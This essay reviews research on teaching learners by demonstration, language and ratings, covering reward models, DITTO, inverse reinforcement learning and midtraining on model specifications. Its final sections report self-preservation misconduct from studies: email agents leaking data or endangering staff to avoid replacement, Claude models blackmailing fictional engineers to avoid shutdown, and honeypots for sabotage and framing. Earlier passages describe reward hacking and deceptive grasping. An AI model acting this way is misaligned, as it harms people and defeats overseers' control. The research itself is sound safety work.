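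The scores of 100 and 98 were nearly tied, but the learners had learned different things. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths estimated from the last three rounds which features each learner valued. Learners whose teachers typed and could see the colours valued pink circles correctly. Those who watched demonstrations valued circles in general but missed the differences between them. If a teacher collects three circles and scores 18, the learner can't tell that two were worth 8 and one was worth 2. Typed teaching had gaps too, because many teachers named the best objects immediately but said late, or never, that triangles were worthless.

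### Rules that are hard to show

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) changed the game to measure what learners knew as well as what they scored. Every object was now pink or blue, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, making eight kinds, each worth 1 or −1. After ten rounds, the learner gave the value of each kind.

The rules had three levels of complexity. The scores in the table come from the psychologist Jacob Feldman and roughly count how many features a logical formula must include to express the rule.

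| Level | Score | Features that matter | Example of what is valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | One | Pink shapes |
| Intermediate | 4 | Two | Solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes |
| High | 6 | Three | Triangles, except solid pink ones, and hollow pink squares |

In the first experiment, with 416 people, learners knew less about more complex rules whether their partners taught them with language or by demonstration, but the drop was larger with demonstration. The published regression implies that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the simplest rules, 2.3 times for the intermediate rules and 3.6 times for the most complex.

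For the intermediate rule, for example, one teacher typed "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". A learner who knows these words and assumes that the teacher left nothing out can work out the value of all eight kinds of object, including any that have not appeared yet.

Suppose instead the teacher demonstrates in a corner with five different objects. The learner starts with the simple idea that the valuable objects are all those with a particular feature or combination of features.

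| What the teacher does | Rules of this form that still fit |
|---|---|
| Collects a solid pink triangle | Solid; pink; triangle; solid pink; solid triangle; pink triangle; solid pink triangle |
| Leaves a hollow pink triangle | Solid; solid pink; solid triangle; solid pink triangle |
| Leaves a solid blue square | Solid pink; solid triangle; solid pink triangle |
| Collects a solid pink square | Solid pink |
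| Collects a hollow blue square | None |

After four moves the learner has a simple rule that covers half of the valuable kinds, but the hollow blue square does not fit it. The learner can start again with a rule that contains "or", or decide that the teacher picked up the last object by mistake. Even a learner who remembers all five moves and trusts them all has no evidence about the other three kinds. There are $2^8 = 256$ ways to assign the two values to eight kinds, and $2^3 = 8$ of them fit what the teacher did. The objects left behind are also weaker evidence than assumed in the table, because a teacher with eight seconds may run out of time.

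Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle for simpler rules than learners who read messages. Sumers and colleagues scored the complexity of the rule implied by each learner's answers. After controlling for the true rule, they found that the demonstration group's rules were about half a point simpler. The effect is small and only just significant (p = 0.045). Some of it may come from the teachers, who had a reason to teach a good-enough rule if it raised the score quickly.

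The second experiment, with 568 people, tested whether language had succeeded because it can name features. It dropped the hardest rules and hid shape, colour and fill from some of the teachers. Hiding these features made typed lessons much less effective but barely affected demonstration, as in the 2020 game. Even with the simplest rules, pairs whose teachers typed without seeing the features earned fewer points than pairs who used demonstration. One such teacher typed out the value of every object in every round, so language could convey the information, but hardly anyone would go to that trouble.

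With the intermediate rules, demonstrators thought the game was easy while their learners thought it was hard. When teachers typed and could see the features, both teachers and learners found it easy. Demonstration moves work from the teacher to the learner, which might suit a busy owner if her robot were good enough at inferring what she wants.

Both studies probably underestimate what demonstration can do, because most demonstrators just played well. In the 2020 game, they scored about as much as people who played alone and could see the values, and when they scored less, the researchers found no teaching strategy that explained it. In the second experiment of the 2023 study, 75% of demonstrations earned the highest possible score. The people who took informative detours across coloured tiles in Ho and colleagues' study had more opportunity to do so than a player with eight seconds.

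### Networks that invent their own signals

Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, compared language and demonstrations using teachers that did choose their demonstrations to be informative. The teachers and students were neural networks that started without a common language, so they lacked the advantage people get from already sharing words such as "pink".

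The teacher network received the value of every colour and shape. The student network had to pick the best of three objects, which the teacher had not seen. In one version, the teacher sent ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80 initially meaningless ones. In the other, it sent two demonstrations, each showing three objects with the best one marked. Training rewarded both networks when the student chose well, so the symbols gradually acquired meanings and the teacher got better at selecting demonstrations. The demonstrations it selected worked better than random ones.

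With three colours and three shapes, demonstration did better than language on sets of values the networks had not seen in training. As the number of colours and shapes rose to six each, demonstration got worse, while language stayed roughly level and overtook it. A likely reason is that the number of possible three-object sets grows from 84 to 7,140, so two such sets cover a smaller share of what the student needs to know. A message meaning "red is good" stays short however many objects are red.

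I put little weight on demonstration's win in the easiest game. Three colours and three shapes allow only $3! \times 3! = 36$ ways to assign the values, and the networks trained on about 29 of them. The language networks did well on those and worse on the rest, so they probably had too few examples to develop a general code, a problem that people who already share a language don't have.

The result for harder games is more useful because it shows that language can outperform even selected demonstrations. Language also worked better when teachers were poorly trained. When teachers trained on only 5% of the possible sets of values, students who received demonstrations did no better than chance, while those who received messages still did well above chance. The teacher sending the messages used only two different ones, so each could convey at most a rough idea of what was good and bad.

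### Saying what to do and saying what matters

An owner can tell her robot "leave that glass on the counter" or "crystal breaks in the dishwasher". Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, call a sentence that names an action an instruction, and one that says what is valuable or harmful a description. Which is better depends on how many choices the learner will make on its own afterwards. If that number is $H$, the average value of a sentence per choice is

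$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{now}} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{later}}$$

$U_{\text{now}}$ is the learner's expected reward from the current choice, and $U_{\text{later}}$ is its expected reward from a choice the speaker can't foresee. Suppose an instruction earns 2 points now and none later, because the learner has to guess if the named object is missing. A description earns 1.5 points now and 1 point later. The instruction earns more on the current choice, but over both choices the instruction averages 1 point and the description averages 1.25.

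To see whether people speak this way, the researchers asked 99 participants to advise tourists picking mushrooms. From menus, they chose 2,772 pieces of advice, such as an instruction to take a particular mushroom or a description of what a colour was worth. They mostly gave instructions to tourists who would visit only the patch on the screen, and descriptions to those who would go on to one or three unknown patches.

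Simulated listeners then used this advice to choose mushrooms in new patches. A listener that took every sentence literally earned an average of 0.79 points per choice. One that inferred how far ahead the adviser was thinking earned 0.94, while two that assumed a fixed number of choices earned 0.83 and 0.91. The best listener took an instruction as a sign that the adviser was thinking only of the current patch, and a description as a sign that the advice applied more widely.

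A robot could use the same clue to judge how long a lesson applies, which it can't learn from eye contact. "Put the vase on the sideboard" may apply only tonight, but "the vase scratches easily" applies every night. Descriptions can also cover dangers that aren't present or that would be unsafe to demonstrate, such as poisonous mushrooms.

An ordinary demonstration, like an instruction, covers only what to do with the objects at hand. This helps to explain the Princeton results, in which typed lessons did well when teachers could describe what made objects valuable and badly when they could refer only to particular objects. The successful lessons seem to have worked more because they made general statements than because they used words.

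### When the learner is a machine

The learners in the Princeton games were people, who knew what "hollow" meant and could guess which features might matter. Language has a less consistent advantage in tests on machines.

*Show or Tell?* (Rosi and Cermelli, 2025) compared programs that mark which parts of an image belong to each kind of object. Some received the names of the objects, and others received example images with the objects outlined. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how well the marked areas overlapped with the correct ones.

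| Images | Best program given names | Best program given five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes (PASCAL VOC) | 62.1 | 45.0 |
| Rubbish (Trash) | 21.1 | 52.5 |
| Tools on a workbench (Toolkits) | 12.9 | 88.9 |

The tools result comes from only six test images, and the programs in the two columns differ in more than the kind of lesson they receive. Giving a name is also a minimal form of telling, since nobody described what the tools look like. Results from examples depended heavily on which ones the program received. On images of pizza, the strongest example-based program's score had a standard deviation of 14.1 points when it had one example of each ingredient. A separate study with the same main title, *Show or Tell?* (2025), found that choosing the better medium for each set of images improved performance by 6% over the best program that used text alone.

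Examples also helped more than explanations in a test of translation. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) gave language models a grammar book for Kalamang, a language absent from their training data. The book explains the grammar and includes over 1,000 translated examples. Adding the explanations to the examples raised the quality score by only 0.7 points for translation into Kalamang and lowered it by 0.3 for translation into English, while removing the examples lowered it by up to 8 points. Examples may be more useful for translation because a translator needs many particular words and phrases as well as rules.

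Even when a short rule fully determines the answer, models can miss the rule and still answer correctly. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave models puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a change. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle, but Claude Sonnet 4 got it right using a rule about the second-lowest code number among the rarest colours. About 27% of the correct answers from OpenAI's o3 came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people, although the researchers couldn't classify another 19% of the human rules.

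Such rules are likely to fail on new cases, so one test case is not enough to measure fidelity. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, gave open-weight models three examples per puzzle and then ten test grids. The best model solved 63% of the grids, but it solved all ten on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Stronger models would presumably do better. Both studies show that examples can leave a rule ambiguous, but neither tested how much stating the rule in words would help.

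Machines may also make different mistakes from people. They share some of the human preference for simplicity. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) found that GPT-4 used the simpler of two rules when the examples fitted both, and *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) found that language models, like people, do worse as rules become more complex. But in *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) found the opposite of the simplification in the Princeton game. They gave four older models 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to leave only one possible rule. The models often predicted new labels accurately, but when asked for the rule, they tended to include irrelevant features.

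### Giving the learner both

No pair in the Princeton games could both show and tell. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths suggest demonstrating the general behaviour first, then correcting details in words. For robots, Hwang and colleagues combined the two by using language to pick out which parts of a demonstration matter. Some evidence from inside language models also suggests that the combination should help. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that instructions and examples activate partly different mechanisms, and that using both improves performance.

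A learner given both examples and verbal instructions may give one of them too much weight. Liu, Wan and Liu told their models which features and which values of those features mattered. For most of their rules, this hint amounted to stating the answer, and the models recovered the rule far more often. When the researchers added a wrong value to the hint, recovery fell sharply, even though the examples were enough to expose the mistake. Repeated examples can also outweigh instructions. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) cites work by Camassa and Shiller in which models abandoned an explicit instruction after seeing a series of examples that contradicted it.

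Stating the rule during training can even teach a model to neglect the images. *Watch and Learn: Teaching Visual In-Context Learning by Removing Textual Shortcuts* (2026), which is unrelated to the earlier *Watch and Learn* work on tutorial videos, trained a vision-language model on the same demonstrations with and without the written rule. The model improved by 17 and 22 points on two measures when the rule was hidden, but by only about 12 on each when the text stated it, because it had learned to read the rule and rely less on the images.

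Demonstrations can also be used to check a written instruction. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge from a written instruction whether a robot had finished its task. With the original instructions, the model often judged the task finished too early. A program then tried other wordings and kept those that best matched three expert demonstrations, which eliminated the early judgments on those demonstrations. Some of the selected instructions described visual patterns that weren't really in the scene. They suited the way the model processes images, but the robot's owner might not recognise them as her request.

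## Demonstrations compared with rewards and ratings

To teach by showing or telling, a person has to be able to do the task or say what matters in it. Rating requires less, since an owner who loads a dishwasher badly and can't explain what makes a load good can still look at two loads and say which she prefers.

### How comparisons become a goal

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure for language models in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, which is unrelated to the robot study of the same name. It begins with demonstrations. Developers fine-tune a model on example answers, which is behaviour cloning applied to text. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to score the preferred answers higher. It treats the scores as predictions of what people will choose:

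$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the other one, and $r$ is the score. If two answers score 3 and 1, the formula predicts that a person will prefer the first 88% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

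Finally, developers train the policy $\pi$ to raise the score without drifting too far from the fine-tuned model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' answers differ, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for differing. Without the penalty, the policy could produce strange answers that the reward model wasn't trained on and scores too highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons.

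A robot can learn much more from one demonstration than from one comparison. Suppose its owner cares about the order in which eight dishes go into the dishwasher, which can be any of 40,320. If she compares two orders, the robot learns that she prefers one to the other. If she demonstrates one, and the robot assumes she picked the best, it can conclude that she likes this order at least as much as any of the other 40,319. But it still doesn't know how the others rank among themselves, which it could learn from enough comparisons. This is why the best kind of feedback in the study by Larian and colleagues depended on how much of it the teacher could give. Emergency stops came last at every amount of feedback, since halting a robot shows only that the person preferred stopping to continuing.

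The robot also has to assume more about its owner to learn from a demonstration than to learn from a comparison. It must assume that she is good at loading a dishwasher, not just that she can recognise the better of two results.

### Praise as a message

The procedure above treats a score as something the learner should get more of. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) examines whether people use rewards that way.

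Their participants trained cartoon dogs on a grid of nine tiles. A dog had to follow a path around four garden tiles and go into a house in the far corner. After each step, the participant responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

People tended to reward steps along the path. This is clear enough as a message, but a dog that only wants treats can earn more by repeatedly stepping forward for a treat and stepping back than by going home. In the first experiment, 36 of 39 participants gave feedback that a dog could exploit by going in circles. Even a loop through the garden earned an average of 1.2 points, on a scale where treats were worth 1, because the rewards on the path outweighed the punishments for trampling the flowers.

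The owner could make the same mistake in her kitchen. Suppose she praises the robot each time it puts a plate in the dishwasher, and the praise is worth one point. Loading eight plates earns eight points, but taking one plate out and putting it back ten times earns ten more, and the robot has no reason to stop. To prevent this, she would have to subtract a point each time the robot took a plate out, so that the gains and losses cancelled as they do in potential shaping.

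A learner could instead treat her praise as evidence about the policy she wants, $\pi^*$:

$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

The history $h$ contains the teacher's response $f_i$ to each action $a_i$ the learner took in situation $s_i$. The calculation resembles Bayesian IRL but uses the teacher's reactions instead of her actions. This learner takes praise to mean that plates belong in the dishwasher, and it gains nothing from hearing the praise again.

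In a later experiment, 180 people each trained one of six learning programs, shown as a dog. Four programs maximised reward and two treated feedback as evidence. All six learned to stay on the path, but only the two that treated feedback as evidence reliably went on to enter the house. People did not reduce the rewards for intermediate steps when a dog started to exploit them. The reward-maximising programs could be taught the full task, because simulated teachers succeeded with all six programs by rewarding only entry into the house and punishing wrong turns.

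People who are punished also look for a message in the punishment. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear meaning to work as well as one that hurts.

A learner that looks for the teacher's message can still misread it. In the first dog experiment, 15 participants mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto a path tile, including steps in the wrong direction. A learner that expected the first kind of teaching would take praise for a step in the wrong direction to mean that the direction was right. Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot had the same problem with demonstrations because it did not know how each person taught.

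Circling is mainly a danger for robots and agents that receive feedback step by step. When raters score a language model's finished answer, the model cannot collect the score twice by repeating a step.

### Four examples or 500 ratings

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of teaching directly in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*. Their method, DITTO, trains a language model to write like a particular person from fewer than ten samples of their writing.

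DITTO turns the samples into comparisons. After brief fine-tuning on the samples, the model writes its own answers to the same prompts, and the program records the person's text as preferred to each answer. As training continues, the program also records the model's later attempts as preferred to its earlier ones. DPO trains the model on these comparisons. A handful of samples can produce as many comparisons as the developer wants without anyone having to rate answers.

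The researchers tested DITTO on 20 writers of emails, blog posts and news articles, with seven samples from each. They used GPT-4 to judge which of two texts sounded more like the writer. They also asked 16 people to supply four emails each and then choose between new emails without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won.

| Method | 20 authors, judged by GPT-4 | 16 people, judging for themselves |
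|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 77% | 69% |
| Fine-tuning on the same samples | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4 with the samples in its prompt | 59% | 52% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the person wrote | – | 47% |
| GPT-4 with only the task | 26% | 27% |

DITTO won even though it started from Mistral 7B, a much weaker model than GPT-4. Many of the 16 participants were doctoral students with prompting experience, but the instructions they wrote did slightly worse than pasting their examples into a prompt. Writing style is a favourable case for demonstration, because few people can describe their own. Current models follow instructions much better than GPT-4 did, so the gap may have narrowed.

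To compare demonstrations with ratings, one of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and rated 500 pairs of answers. Training the original model on 500 ratings of its answers did not bring its writing close to the researcher's. Even a model first fine-tuned on the demonstrations needed more than 500 ratings to match DITTO.

One person's data can't establish the exact ratio, but the likely reason applies widely. A rater can only choose among the things a model already does. Both answers in a pair sounded like Mistral, so choosing between them revealed little about how the researcher writes. Similarly, if a robot puts the vase in the dishwasher on every attempt, the owner can't reveal that it should stay on the table by comparing those attempts.

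DITTO also has drawbacks. It took 15 minutes, compared with two for fine-tuning, and the trained models forgot some general skills. When asked for a program, they often replied, "I have no idea how to write code." The researchers fixed this by switching off the added weights for such requests. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a few examples to work out how to rewrite a text profile of the user for each kind of task, without changing the model's weights. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) learns from users' follow-up messages in ordinary conversations and needs neither examples nor ratings.

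### Reward models without ratings

Developers can also use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to extract a reward model from demonstrations. In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) start from the idea of training a classifier to distinguish demonstrations from a model's own answers, then using its output as a score. They point out that the classifier may learn to identify who wrote an answer instead of judging how good it is. If GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, the reward model may give higher scores to answers that contain phrases GPT-4 often uses.

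Their remedy was to compare the model's answers from before and after fine-tuning on the demonstrations. Both sets come from the same model, so the differences mostly reflect what the demonstrations taught it. They used the resulting reward model to pick the best of several answers. On harmlessness prompts, its picks won 42% of comparisons with those of a reward model trained on preferences and lost 23%, with the rest tied. On helpfulness prompts, they won 32% and lost 38%. The two approaches look about equal, but GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, which may have favoured the reward model trained on GPT-4's answers.

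Zeng and colleagues alternate between training the policy to raise its current score and retraining the reward model so that the demonstrations outscore the policy's latest answers. With a version of Mistral 7B, the reward model's average accuracy at picking the better of two answers rose from 56% to 70%, but its accuracy on the safety questions fell from 62% to 49%, no better than guessing. A likely cause is that the method's only bad examples are the policy's own answers. If those contain few dangerous replies, the reward model never learns to recognize one, whereas a rater could have marked one as bad.

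In another of their tests, a small model learned to summarise from 10,000 demonstrations written by a larger model, and its win rate against that model rose from 24% to 33%. The larger model had learned from human ratings, so the small one learned people's preferences indirectly.

A more recent method, from *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026), uses a reward simple enough for a person to inspect. It describes each answer with eight numbers for its helpfulness, harmlessness, length and topics. A classifier learns which combinations of these numbers distinguish GPT-5.1's answers from those of the model in training, and the researchers refit it as that model changes. They trained one small model to answer both adults and children, with a separate reward for each audience. Another AI model judged its answers against the original model's.

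| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 4,000 demonstrations | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO with the demonstrations as preferred answers | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then the reward learned from demonstrations | 85.8% |

Maximizing the two quality scores made the fine-tuned model worse. The learned reward used the same scores, but the demonstrations also showed how good answers combine them with other features. This advantage appeared only after fine-tuning, since the learned reward and the raw scores did equally well, at about 72%, when starting from the original model. None of these methods used new human ratings, so the table compares only ways of using demonstrations and automatic scores.

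Other researchers apply the idea to reasoning, where a program often can't check the answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a model to reason its way to expert-like answers while a critic learns to tell its answers from the experts'. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses its learned reward to locate errors within a chain of reasoning. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) argues that ordinary fine-tuning already learns an implicit reward for each word or part of a word. If so, copying behaviour and inferring a goal are less distinct in language models than their definitions suggest.

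### What raters can and cannot judge

People can rate work they couldn't produce. A robot's owner who can't cook can still tell which of two soups is better, and her ratings could train the robot to cook better than she does. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred summaries by models trained on ratings to the human-written summaries in the training data.

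Demonstrations make it harder for a model to surpass the person teaching it. Shaikh and colleagues prove that DITTO can do so under certain conditions, but the method always records the person's text as better than the model's, which is wrong once the model writes better than the person.

Rating also takes less physical effort than demonstrating. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), 12 people who answered questions about their preferences rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, while another 12 who guided a robot by hand rated it at 31.7. And a rater can mark a dangerous action as bad without performing it.

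Ratings can reward behavior that only looks right, because people judge what they can see. In 2017, OpenAI reported that a simulated robot trained on people's comparisons of video clips learned to hold its hand between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Someone demonstrating the task by steering the arm would have had to pick the object up.

Appearances can also sway raters who can see the true scores. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared animated clips, with each clip's true score displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them chose the lower-scoring clip because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy. Such ratings are correct if a robot's owner wants it to move gracefully, but they teach it the wrong thing if the owner wants clean plates.

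### The right reward and the wrong goal

Even a perfectly accurate reward doesn't guarantee that a learner will acquire the right goal. In a new situation, the learner may keep its skills but use them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. Going to the end had earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level.

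Demonstrations on those levels would have left the same doubt, since a player who runs right and takes the coin fits both goals. Varying the coin's position is the remedy in both cases. When the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. If the vase always stands in the middle of the table, a robot that earns a point for leaving it there may likewise learn to leave whatever is in the middle. The owner could score the robot correctly every evening and not discover this until she moves the vase.

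### Which signals people choose

In most experiments, researchers decide in advance whether people will rate or demonstrate. *Teaching is a Process* left the choice to participants. The study showed 34 people videos of two robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One robot cleaned a floor, and the other pushed a box of medication across a table. After each video, participants wrote how they would help.

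Their 204 answers contained five kinds of signal: evaluative feedback ("give positive feedback when the robot orients towards the mess"), corrections, demonstrations, information such as a map of the room, and deliberately holding back to let the robot carry on. Some people didn't want to send a signal and instead proposed adding a sensor or removing some of the vases the robot had to avoid. Participants could only write, so even their demonstrations were descriptions of a movement. The answers are therefore better evidence of what people would like to do than of what they would do with a robot in front of them.

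A robot built only to maximise reward could misinterpret a drop in rewards. In one of the dog experiments by Ho and colleagues, people gradually reduced their rewards for correct steps while the dog performed perfectly day after day, presumably because they felt less need to repeat themselves. To a robot that maximises reward, the same steps would seem to be losing their value.

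## Demonstrations compared with written principles in training language models

A company that trains a language model has preferences about how the model behaves in millions of conversations that its staff will never read. Some companies publish these preferences, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in its constitution. Developers can train a model to follow such a document using examples of the behaviour it asks for, text that explains the document, or both.

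### Two kinds of text

An example conversation pairs a user's message with a reply in which the assistant behaves as intended. The other kind of training data is documents that discuss the intended values, and often the reasons for them, in the form of ordinary writing such as blog posts, emails, forum threads and research papers. Developers usually add these documents during midtraining, after the model has learned from general text and before they fine-tune it on conversations.

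The mathematics is the same for both. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is a text, $x_t$ is its token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before that token, $N$ is the total number of tokens, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. Developers count every token in documents, but often count only the assistant's words in conversations.

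A model fine-tuned on conversations learns what the assistant says. Training on documents instead teaches a model what people write about the assistant, so it might describe an honest assistant perfectly without behaving like one.

### Two lessons from the same cheeses

Li, Wichers and colleagues tested whether documents can settle what examples leave open. Suppose a developer wants a model to favour affordable, accessible things, but has only conversations in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Those preferences also fit a fondness for American things, or no value at all beyond a taste in cheese. In Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), *Model Spec Midtraining*, the experiment went as follows:

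1. The researchers wrote two specifications with the same cheese preferences. One explained them by affordability, the other by pro-American values.
2. They generated documents discussing each specification, and trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on each set.
3. They fine-tuned both copies on exactly the same cheese conversations.
4. They tested the first copy's preferences in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second copy's opinions on economic and cultural questions.

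Each copy generalised to the value in its own documents. Copies trained on the documents without the cheese conversations showed the value less strongly, so the conversations apparently strengthened a value that was stated only in the documents.

That last effect is the important one. Documents full of praise for America could make a model more pro-American whatever it later learned about cheese, and then the examples would have played no part. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as the published materials allowed, on six models, and separated the two effects. If $T$ is how strongly a model shows the value, $D$ means it had the documents and $C$ means it had the cheese conversations, they calculated

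$$T(D, C) - T(\text{no } D, C) - T(D, \text{no } C) + T(\text{no } D, \text{no } C)$$

A positive result means that the documents make more difference when the cheese conversations follow them.

| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 | +0.16 |
| Gemma | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| OLMo | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Qwen | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.20 | +0.01 |
| Granite | +0.08 | +0.06 |

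The seven values of 0.04 or more are statistically significant, though Gemma's 0.04 is only barely so. Llama, the family in the original experiment, showed the effect for America but not for affordability, and Nemo showed the reverse. OLMo, Qwen and Nemo were more pro-American with the documents alone than with the documents and the cheese. OLMo's positive value in the table therefore means only that the documents made a decline smaller.

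Each result rests on a single training run, and the replication was approximate. Even so, developers could not rely on the cheese effect. Documents can determine how a model generalises from ambiguous examples, but they did not in about half of these cases.

### An agent that is about to be replaced

Li and colleagues then ran a test closer to a real safety problem, in which the model works as a company's email agent. It learns from the emails that the company may replace it, and it can prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The training conversations were single exchanges with a user, so the test was very different from them.

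The specification for this experiment dealt with self-preservation. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist thinking about impermanence. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
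| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

When Baines and colleagues ran their own tests of the released models, the first two rows came out almost the same. For documents followed by examples, they measured 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3. Adding documents therefore improved the result by about 45 percentage points for one model and only about three for the other.

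The benefit also depends on how many examples a developer has. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Documents helped at every size, and with them Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many examples to reach the same result. But with enough examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3 got close to zero harmful actions without any documents. This test can't show which method is better at that point, because neither has room to improve. Documents may mostly reduce the number of examples needed, which is still useful when good examples are scarce.

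### Rules, subrules and reasons

A developer who writes principles down has to decide whether to rely on clear rules or on values and judgement. According to Anthropic's constitution, clear rules are predictable but "fail to anticipate every situation", whereas judgement can adapt (quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, 2026). The opposite worry is that values are too vague to constrain anyone.

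Li and colleagues compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules. Another added the reasons for each rule, and the third added detailed subrules until it was as long as the one with reasons. Both additions reduced harmful actions. They differed more in how often the models twisted their own safety rules to justify doing harm:

| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
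|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

Since the two longer specifications were the same length, the reasons must have contributed something beyond extra text.

A later experiment found almost no benefit from giving reasons for rules. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on each of three constitutions that shared five rules. The first gave no reasons for the rules, in the second they applied because the constitution assigned them, and in the third four of them followed from the fifth, which was to be pro-American. The models learned these reasons, and when asked to explain a choice, one cited its constitution and another cited outcomes for America. But their behaviour on tests of honesty and harmful action differed little, both before and after further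 training that rewarded them for breaking the rules.

A reason probably helps a learner only if it bears on where the rule applies, which would help reconcile the two studies. In the third constitution, the model must not help anyone cause serious harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That reason doesn't help the model decide what counts as serious harm. An owner who tells her robot that crystal breaks in the dishwasher has given it a way to decide about the vase, but an owner who says "because my mother never did it" has not. Neither study tested this explanation directly, and Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution.

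No amount of explanation makes a specification fully precise. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that people and models use considerable discretion when applying even a detailed specification. Two raters who follow the same text can therefore train a model toward different behavior.

### Examples that include their reasons

Anthropic's researchers approached the problem through examples. In tests, the company's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what the company tried in response.

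They measured misconduct with honeypots, which are invented situations that tempt a model to do wrong. The three honeypots offered chances to blackmail someone, sabotage a competitor's research and frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did wrong 22% of the time on average.

The researchers tried to correct the behaviour by demonstration. Claude generated thousands of situations much like the test, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Fine-tuning on these transcripts lowered the misconduct rate only to 15%.

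They then produced new transcripts by giving the assistant an extra instruction. The one that worked best was to think carefully about its role, oppose deception, work openly within established rules and leave final decisions to humans. In these transcripts the assistant still resisted, but it now discussed its ethical obligations instead of just doing the task. The researchers deleted the instruction before training, so the model was trained only on the resulting behaviour. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of 85 million tokens.

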